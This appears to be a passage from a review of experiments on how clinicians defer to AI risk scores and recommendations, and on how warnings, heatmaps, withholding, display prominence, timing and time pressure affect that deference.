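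Reviewers then scored the answers without knowing each physician's group. Under the scoring rules reproduced in Syfrah (2026), a physician earned 1 point for each plausible diagnosis and 1 for each correct finding for or against it. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable but less accurate one earned 9, so a physician misled by a planted error into the wrong diagnosis lost many points.

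Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). That is roughly half the drop in scores that the planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval ranges from a trivial benefit to reversing nearly all of that drop.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the nudge made no difference where the recommendation was sound, it raised scores by about 15 points where the recommendation was faulty. If it also made physicians doubt sound recommendations and lowered their scores on those cases by 5 points, the gain on the faulty ones was about 20. Only separate results for sound and faulty recommendations could show how much good advice the physicians disregarded.

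Half the recommendations contained a serious error, so even a nudge that made physicians rely less on all recommendations, including the correct ones, could have raised their scores.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two parts of the nudge, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The accuracy figure is a reliability warning, and the neurosurgeons who read a figure of that kind came to trust their AI more. The traffic light is a signal about the individual case. Separating their effects would have required two more groups, one shown only the figure and one shown only the lights. The trial therefore did not test whether the lights were responsible, though they are a natural explanation because only they distinguished one case from another.

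### How the researchers produced the colours

Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour. The researchers used three models so that a poorly calibrated rating from one would have less effect.

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical test questions.
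- Orange meant that it was at or above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and even then a standard caution stayed on the screen.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, which is below that accuracy, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, and the light is orange. The rule compares the average rating with ChatGPT's accuracy, but a language model's stated confidence need not match how often it is right. Three models that usually gave ratings around 95% would almost never produce a red light, even if the recommendations were poor.

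A hospital could produce these colours, because the method needs only three extra queries per recommendation and does not use the correct diagnosis. It is much less certain that the colours would be as informative on a ward. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may well make it too and rate the recommendation highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the recommendations.

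The method would need changes before a hospital could apply it to a sepsis score, because the score is a number with no written reasoning for another model to check. A vendor could instead flag missing inputs, such as the absent blood count, or patients unlike those in the training data. Both flags would be easy to add, but each covers only one source of error, and a score can still be wrong for a typical patient with a complete record.

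### When the system shows that it is certain

A display that marks some outputs as doubtful also implies that the rest are safe. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested showing clinicians the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnostic performance, but performance fell when the display showed high certainty. The reviewers suggest that this may reflect automation bias. If the AI's certainty had been a good guide to its accuracy, clinicians should have done best in the high-certainty cases.

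Mistakes marked as certain can do harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system marks 800 of 1,000 outputs as certain, and 95% of those are right. It marks the other 200 as uncertain, and 60% of those are right. The labels are informative, but 40 of the 120 errors are marked certain. A doctor who stops checking outputs marked certain will accept all 40, including any she would have caught without the label.

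In the other study, experts did better with recommendations the AI gave with low certainty when they also saw an explanation, but nonexperts did not. Telling a junior doctor that an output is doubtful may achieve little unless she can work out what is wrong with it or ask someone who can.

### Heatmaps that exposed the fault

An explanation is a less direct signal because it shows what lay behind an output but leaves the clinician to decide whether to believe the output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians could use explanations to recognise a biased model. Their experiment, mentioned earlier, randomly assigned which clinicians saw an explanation.

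The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed the first two cases without help and six more with an AI's ratings. The AI was a standard model in three of those six cases and a systematically biased one in the other three, according to Miliard, in *JAMA research*. The ninth case came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

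The researchers deliberately built biases into the models. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and another was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients. A third reacted to blur in the chest X-ray. Of the participants, 226 saw each rating with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray behind it, and 231 saw only the ratings. The biased models' heatmaps revealed the bias. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes one that highlighted body fat as the basis for a diagnosis of heart failure.

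The clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments when working alone. The table, based on figures in The Hospitalist, shows how much the AI changed their accuracy.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps made little difference to the harm from biased ratings. Without heatmaps, most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, as expected from models that overdiagnosed patients who were old or overweight. A biased rating also lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard rating raised it. At those rates, a model without heatmaps raises average accuracy only if its ratings are free of such bias for at least about four in five patients.

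Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the team meant the explanations to make it obvious that the model was focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The team expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

But a heatmap doesn't come with a warning when something is wrong. University of Michigan IHPI reports that in patients over 80, some heatmaps highlighted low bone density. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise the low bone density, know that it has no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the rating was unfounded. She also had to do this with a plausible rating already on the screen, for an elderly patient who might really have pneumonia. Radiologists, who read X-rays all day, might have done better than these participants, who treat patients on the ward.

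Nobody had told the participants that some of the models were biased, so the experiment tested whether they could discover a fault, not whether they would act on a disclosed one. In the loan experiment, laypeople made fairer decisions when they had both explanations and a disclosure of bias than when they had explanations alone. The clinicians might likewise have used the heatmaps better if they had been told, for example, that "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80".

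Other research on explanations for clinicians is mixed. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often, while in two others clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing an explanation of wrong advice.

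One comparison in the review supports giving clinicians signals about the individual patient. Explanations of a particular decision worked better than descriptions of the model's design and overall performance. They raised diagnostic performance in one study and agreement with the AI in another, though higher agreement is an improvement only when the AI is right.

### Withholding a doubtful output

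If clinicians cannot ignore a wrong output once they have seen it, a hospital could use selective prediction, in which the system shows its output only when it is likely to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly attending physicians in hospital medicine.

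The clinicians again assessed patients with respiratory failure. An AI gave each patient three scores from 0 to 100, for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and a score of 50 or more suggested that the patient had the condition. The clinicians estimated the likelihood of each condition and chose whether to give the standard treatment, which was antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

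Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six included at least one score that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. Before the AI cases, the second group had to identify the correct meaning of this message, which was that the AI might or might not suspect the condition and that the clinician should make her own assessment.

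The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was classed as harmful.

| | No AI | Harmful score shown | Harmful score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
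| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI, a statistically significant increase. They also missed more diagnoses, 46% compared with 39%, but that difference was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

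Results were better for diagnostic accuracy, the prespecified primary outcome, which recovered almost completely, to 62%. But the errors had changed, with fewer false diagnoses and more missed ones. Clinicians had become more willing to rule out the condition, and a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed this change.

Perhaps clinicians took the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had passed the check on what the message meant. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen made the conditions they rated come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may look less hard for another.

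The rise in missed treatments appeared mainly among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice (30% without AI, 43% with scores withheld). Among the 78 who had, the rise was small (35% and 37%). Clinicians may learn with experience what a withheld score means, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

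The comparison with unaided work is weaker because the cases without AI always came first, and tired or hurried clinicians might miss more in later cases with or without AI. When the AI's scores were mostly right, missed treatments did not rise in the later cases (15% without AI, 13% and 11% with it). This makes tiredness a less likely explanation, though good advice could have hidden its effect. Withholding the harmful scores did not discourage clinicians from using the others. With mostly correct scores, clinicians made 83% of treatment decisions correctly, compared with 76% without AI.

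The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid all the wrong ones, plus a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A hospital can't do this for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown. It would have to rely on an estimate of uncertainty, like the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and wrong outputs that looked certain would stay on the screen. The 55% is therefore closer to a best case for withholding than to what a hospital should expect.

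The finding also casts doubt on evidence from simulations. Most earlier evaluations of selective prediction did not test how clinicians respond when an output is withheld. They took answers that clinicians and an AI had given separately, applied a rule for withholding, and assumed that clinicians would do as well after a withheld output as they had done alone. On that assumption, the clinicians in this study would have made 62% of treatment decisions correctly and missed 31% of needed treatments, but they actually made 55% correctly and missed 42%. The gap in accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra missed treatments are harder to attribute to chance, and these simulations cannot detect them.

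A sepsis score is a single output, so withholding it would leave no other scores on the screen to draw the doctor's attention. In a wildlife conservation task that Jabbour and colleagues cite, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, withholding reduced the harm from incorrect output. But if the hospital withholds a doubtful sepsis score, no alert appears, and unless the screen shows that the score is missing, the doctor sees what she would see for a low-risk patient.

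## How prominently the score is shown, and whether it comes first

A hospital that keeps a doubtful score on the screen still has to decide how to show it. For the surgical patient with a sepsis score of 60%, the software could display a description ("sepsis risk 60%") or an instruction ("start antibiotics"). It could put the message in a side column or in a red window that the doctor must close before continuing. It could show the message as soon as she opens the record, or only after she has entered her own estimate. Form, prominence and timing often change together, since a pop-up tends to appear early and contain an instruction, but each may affect deference differently.

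### An instruction or a description

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam and colleagues compared the two forms. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or Black, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

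One group worked without AI. The others saw the output of a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for Black or Muslim men. Some saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag when the model suggested the police ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence") and no flag when it suggested medical help.

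The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means participants treated the two groups of men alike. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of Black men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black men against white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
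| Clinicians: Muslim men against men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: Black men against white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim men against men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for the biased recommendation differ significantly from 1. Clinicians and non-experts who showed no bias on their own became biased when given a biased model's recommendations about what to do, but not when the model only flagged a risk.

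The evidence that flags are safer is stronger for religion than for race. The difference between the clinicians' two ratios has a P value of 0.03 for Muslim men and 0.25 for Black men, based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. The researchers caution that stating a man's race may not trigger the hidden prejudices that a name or a voice would, so participants may have been less neutral than they appeared.

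A second analysis measured deference directly, as the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it relative to when it did not.

| Participants and form of output | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians: flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Non-experts: flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags reduced deference to the unbiased model too. Clinicians still gave its flags some weight while ignoring the biased model's, which looks like appropriate reliance. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found its advice unreasonable. But the cases had no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether clinicians who ignored a flag made better decisions.

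Nobody told the participants that a model was biased, so the flag was not a disclosure warning. Unlike a warning about a particular group, the flag can be worded without knowing whom the model disadvantages. The clinician can also check it by rereading the summary for signs of violence. Most risk scores are already descriptive in this sense, but a hospital that ties a threshold to an action ("score above 50: give antibiotics") turns the score into an instruction.

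### A pop-up or an icon

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that varied how prominently an alert about suicide risk appeared. The trial involved 71 clinicians, mostly doctors, in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. At check-in, a model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the patient's record showed either a pop-up and a small icon, or the icon alone. The icon carried the words "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over it opened the same pop-up.

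Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 encounters with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the icon alone (4%). They documented an assessment in 22% of encounters with the pop-up and 4% with the icon alone. The year before, when the clinics had no display, the rate of documented assessment for comparable patients was 8%, so the icon apparently did not increase assessments.

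The trial's figures suggest that the score was too high, although the trial did not test what clinicians do when a score is wrong. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but the records showed none. Vanderbilt's records may have missed attempts treated elsewhere, but are unlikely to have missed that many. Clinicians still acted on the score about ten times as often when it interrupted them. Acting on it meant asking a short set of questions, which is closer to checking the score than deferring to it. An inaccurate score could do more harm if the pop-up recommended a drug.

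A review, *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, found non-interruptive displays in 22 of 44 published studies and interruptive alerts in 18.

Even a small visual cue can affect a diagnosis. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding, and a red triangle marked those scored at 60% or above. A finding at 60% therefore had a triangle and one at 59% did not, although the difference in confidence was negligible.

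Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored at 55% to 59%, and 48% of those it scored at 60% to 65%. The researchers estimated that the jump in reporting at the 60% threshold itself was 24 percentage points for this group, and 11 points for the other eight radiologists, who gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output.

Those eight changed their minds about only 4% of the flagged findings, so most of their increase probably reflects what was visible in the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of what the triangle added when radiologists saw it from the start. Colour was only part of this, because the triangle also meant that the AI classed the finding as present. A sepsis alert likewise combines a conspicuous signal with a classification, even when the score is only one point over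 the hospital's threshold.

### A box around the finding

A more prominent display does not always increase deference. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw the verdict "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each time. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

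In one session, a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's verdict was "abnormal". The researchers also varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay on file. The table covers only the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
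| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI verdicts did a lot of harm in every session. Radiologists missed fewer cancers with the box than without it (P = 0.04). Needless follow-up also fell, but the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. The box also helped radiologists when the AI had correctly found a cancer.

A box draws the radiologist's attention, but it also makes the AI's result easier to check, because the radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether anything is there. Easier checking cannot directly explain the fall in missed cancers, since X-rays the AI labeled "normal" had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for the ones without boxes.

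Practice is another possible explanation, because the session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same images for the fourth time. The study was also tiny, with six radiologists recruited and only five analysed, because one saw through the cover story. Each session produced only 20 readings of the four cancers that the AI called normal, and the apparent benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings.

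Telling radiologists that the AI's result would not be kept in the file reduced needless follow-up (P = 0.03) but did not significantly reduce missed cancers. The researchers think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement will be on record. The effect could be larger in a hospital, where a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, but the experiment included five radiologists and had no legal consequences, so its evidence is only suggestive.

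A missing mark can also mislead readers. In a mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, 21% of readers recognised a cancer that the software had not marked, compared with 46% of readers working without the software.

### Judging before the score appears

If the doctor has to enter her own estimate before the score appears, the score can influence only her final estimate. The two groups of veterinary radiologists allow a comparison between showing the score first and asking for the estimate first.

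| Outcome | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers overall | 91% | 90% |
| Correct on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

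The clearer findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. (Agreement was high in both groups partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays.)

Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer deferred to it slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. On the clearer findings, judging first raised accuracy by 4 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points where the AI was right. At those rates, judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time overall, more often than either group of radiologists. The differences in accuracy were small, and the experiment had too few participants to measure them reliably.

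Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own in about 95% of the cases where the AI's output differed. Diagnosing first did not make the task take longer, perhaps because they spent so little time on the AI's output.

Radiologists who saw the AI from the start were more willing to ask for help in some disagreements. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would consult a colleague in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who made their own judgment first. A few radiologists accounted for much of this, and some never asked. Still, a doctor who seeks a second opinion when she disagrees with the score may help her patient more than one who keeps her first answer.

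*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people an AI's rating before and after they made their own judgment, in online experiments with 150 and 260 laypeople. Participants read witness statements about a crime and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating, supposedly from an AI, that contradicted the statements in one case out of three.

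In the first experiment, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating gave the correct answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The people who judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change their answer. At that point, only 43% of them were correct, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the rating from the start.

Few participants accepted the wrong rating outright. The published counts imply that of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, 32 kept to the correct answer, and 32 chose "medium". Someone who moves from "low" to "medium" because an AI's rating is "high" has partly deferred to it, and a hospital that counted only full agreement with a score would miss this.

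The second experiment used nine cases and a finer scale for participants' own judgements. Participants who judged before seeing the AI's ratings again made better initial judgements when the AI was wrong. But once participants had to confirm or change the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first were correct in all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of the others.

Other experiments with laypeople had mixed results on whether judging first helps. Green and Chen (2019) found that people were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who judged first followed wrong advice less often, according to Agudo and colleagues. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* detected no difference between judging before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction, according to Fogliato and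 colleagues.

Good advice can help less when it is shown late. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, had 297 general practitioners in England diagnose nine simulated patients. One group read a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient any questions. Another gave a diagnosis first and then saw the remaining possibilities. Accuracy was 63% without help, 69% with the early list, and 65% with the late list, and the gain from the late list was not significant. The full list always contained the correct diagnosis, so the experiment did not test whether doctors benefit from seeing bad advice late. A list of about 17 diagnoses also steers doctors less strongly toward one conclusion than a single score does.

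Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI and found only one that tested whether clinicians should see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. Clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the recommendation first.

Clinicians may choose for themselves whether to consult a tool before or after making a decision. *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system* describes a tool for patients with new chest pain. In two thirds of the observed cases, clinicians consulted it only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left the room. They disagreed with its advice on tests in almost half of all cases, and kept to their original decision every time. They deferred to the tool so little that a warning about its unreliability could hardly have reduced their deference further.

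### Why a warning may come too late

Research on anchoring suggests why a warning may fail once a doctor has seen the score. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, found that people had difficulty avoiding the influence of an irrelevant number even when warned about it.

Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argue that a warning works for some anchors and not for others. Someone guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100 °C, which she knows is too high, and adjust downwards. She supplied this anchor herself, and she tends to stop adjusting too soon, but a warning or a payment for accuracy can make her continue.

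The researchers think a number supplied by someone else works differently from one people come up with themselves. It brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts shape the estimate. People don't notice themselves adjusting from anything, so trying harder doesn't help. In the experiments, warnings and payments changed people's answers when they had come up with the anchor themselves, but not when the researchers had provided it.

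A risk score can anchor a doctor's judgment by bringing to mind the evidence that fits it. A doctor who sees a sepsis score of 60% may think of the patient's fever and fast pulse. If she then reads that the score is unreliable, she can discount the number, but she is still thinking of the fever and pulse, which now seem like her own reasons for suspecting sepsis. This may partly explain why most physicians in one myeloma scenario kept to the model's treatment after a late disclosure, although a wish to stay consistent could explain it equally well.

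Putting the warning before the score would not solve the problem, since people in the anchoring experiments were warned in advance and still anchored. It could still reduce any deference that comes from trust.

A doctor who estimates the risk before seeing the score anchors on her own estimate. If she adjusts too little from it, she will resist a bad score but also underuse a good one, much as the veterinary radiologists did. By Epley and Gilovich's account, advice to adjust further is most likely to work when people generate the anchor themselves. A hospital could therefore ask for the doctor's estimate, show her the score, and then tell her how much weight to give it. No trial with clinicians appears to have tested that sequence.

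### The prominence of the warning itself

No study appears to have varied the prominence of a warning about a score, or tested the same warning beside a prominent score and a less prominent one. The review by Jackson and colleagues describes neither experiment. It covers studies up to May 2025 and excludes those with fewer than 30 participants, so a smaller or more recent experiment may exist.

The closest evidence on prominence comes from the version of the bail experiment that used strong graphical warnings. Laypeople who saw them deferred less to the score, but mostly in cases where they should have deferred. That version also added feedback and payment, so the effect of prominence can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

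In the suicide-screening trial, clinicians rarely acted on an unobtrusive icon about suicide risk, so they probably wouldn't open one about the limits of a score either. A pop-up would reach more of them, but it would also add an interruption to a screen that may already have too many.

Testing a warning with only one kind of display could be misleading. Suppose doctors who disagree with a score follow it 50% of the time when it is discreet and 80% when it is prominent, and that a warning lowers these figures to 30% and 75%. A trial with the discreet score would find a drop of 20 percentage points, but a hospital that used the same warning beside a prominent pop-up score would see a drop of only 5. To detect this difference, a trial needs four groups, with the score prominent or discreet and the warning present or absent, and each group has to judge both right and wrong scores.

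A hospital that doubts its score could also display the score less prominently instead of making the warning more prominent. Judging by the neurology clinics, its doctors would then seldom act on the score, even when it was right.

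## Time pressure

A doctor who sees a risk score, and perhaps a warning about it, may have ten other patients waiting, and this time pressure could make her defer to the score more or less. Checking a sepsis score means looking at the blood tests, the wound and the trend in the pulse, and a doctor with no time for that may accept the number. The review by Goddard and colleagues is often cited for this prediction. But opening and reading the score also takes time, so she might skip it and go with her first impression.

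Deferring more under time pressure can also be right. A doctor who is normally more accurate than a score should usually keep her own answer when they disagree, but if time pressure makes her less accurate than the score, she should usually defer to it. An experiment therefore shows that time pressure does harm only if clinicians under pressure accept more incorrect scores, not just more scores overall.

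### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology staff: 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

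Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate beside each one. The estimates came from a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

In both rounds, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers based that limit on the fastest pilot tester's average time per image. The screen blurred the image and the AI's output after three quarters of the time. Participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended, so the limit restricted their viewing time but didn't stop them from thinking longer.

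| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average shift towards the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Model coefficient for own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
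| Model coefficient for the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI improved accuracy overall, and hurried participants who had it made smaller errors on average than unhurried participants without it.

To count negative consultations, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. The rate of negative consultations was the same with and without the time limit. But with so few cases, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the limit could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment showing it. Participants switched from wrong to right after correct advice 29 times, and from right to wrong 38 times. By this measure the AI did more harm than good, although it reduced the average error.

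Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the errors in negative consultations were 8 points larger under the time limit. They did not test this difference for significance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a P value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that participants gave the AI more weight under the time limit is somewhat stronger. The average shift was 0.48 without the limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.017). A statistical model also predicted the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. In that model, when the AI's estimate was 20 points higher, the final estimate was about 8 points higher without the limit and 10 points higher with it. The researchers did not test whether the AI estimate's coefficient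 differed between the two conditions.

An increase of this size may have been appropriate. If the AI's typical error equalled that of an unhurried pathologist, the best weight on its advice would be 0.5. The participants' own errors grew by about 13% under the time limit, which would raise the best weight to 0.56. The assumption of roughly equal accuracy is plausible, since the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 assessments and further away in 234.

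### The two-week gap between estimates

No group repeated the task without the AI, so nobody knows how much the participants' estimates would have changed anyway. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one pathologist may well give different answers two weeks apart. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the AI's estimate is 35%, and a participant's estimate rises from 22% to 28%. That change counts as a negative consultation even if the participant never looked at the AI's estimate.

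The measure of average shift has a similar weakness, because it ignores direction. If a participant's first estimate is 30%, the AI says 50% and her final estimate is 20%, she has moved away from the advice. Her ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but her score on this measure is 0.25. The AI's coefficient can also be positive without any deference, because a good second estimate and a good AI estimate both follow the true tumour percentage. If time pressure makes people's estimates less consistent, all these figures could rise even if nobody defers more. The AI probably did influence the participants, since their accuracy improved, but the experiment is only suggestive evidence that time pressure increased that influence.

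The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap arises automatically, because any accurate final estimate will lie nearer to accurate advice, so not all of it can be attributed to appropriate reliance. Rosbach and colleagues did not split these figures by time limit, so it is unclear whether hurried participants gave more weight to good advice, bad advice or both.

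### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants shifted less towards the AI. The researchers sorted them into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and the shift fell by 0.06 from each band to the next. The most experienced therefore shifted about 0.18 less than the least experienced, though only two participants had under five years of experience.

Participants also shifted slightly less on images where they had felt confident working alone (P = 0.050), and more on images where they felt confident when using the AI. Confidence may not have caused the larger shift, because people may feel surer after agreeing with the system.

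The analysis of experience left out the time limit, so it cannot show whether experience protects clinicians in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that experienced pathologists may make too little use of accurate advice. In a doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) found a similar pattern among general practitioners. Those with less experience changed their prescriptions more often after seeing advice, but did not make more harmful changes.

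### Three papers about the same 28 people

Two earlier papers by the group report on the same participants. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, report 19 negative consultations in each condition, as the 2026 paper does, and the group describes the 2026 paper as an extension of that report. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), the participant numbers also match in every age, gender and experience band, and the participants judged the same kind of images in the same way. The three papers therefore count as one experiment.

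*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* separately analyses confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs) in cases where the participant and the AI erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the participant's first estimate, the further the participant's final estimate was from the AI's. This relationship was weaker under the time limit (a coefficient of 0.56, against 0.65 without it), and the researchers infer that time pressure reduced confirmation bias.

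The weaker relationship may simply be the same apparent rise in deference, measured in another way. A participant who always moves 35% of the way to the AI's figure leaves 65% of the distance, whether or not the AI confirms her view. If she moves 44% of the way when hurried, she leaves 56%. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed weight on the AI's figure could produce such a relationship and ran a second analysis to rule this out, but they did not repeat it for the time limit.

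### Face matching after a brief look

For *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recruited 129 laypeople online in the United States. Participants saw 78 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave an answer, saw the output of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer. They had unlimited time to respond but could not look at the faces again.

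| Viewing time | Changed their answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% |

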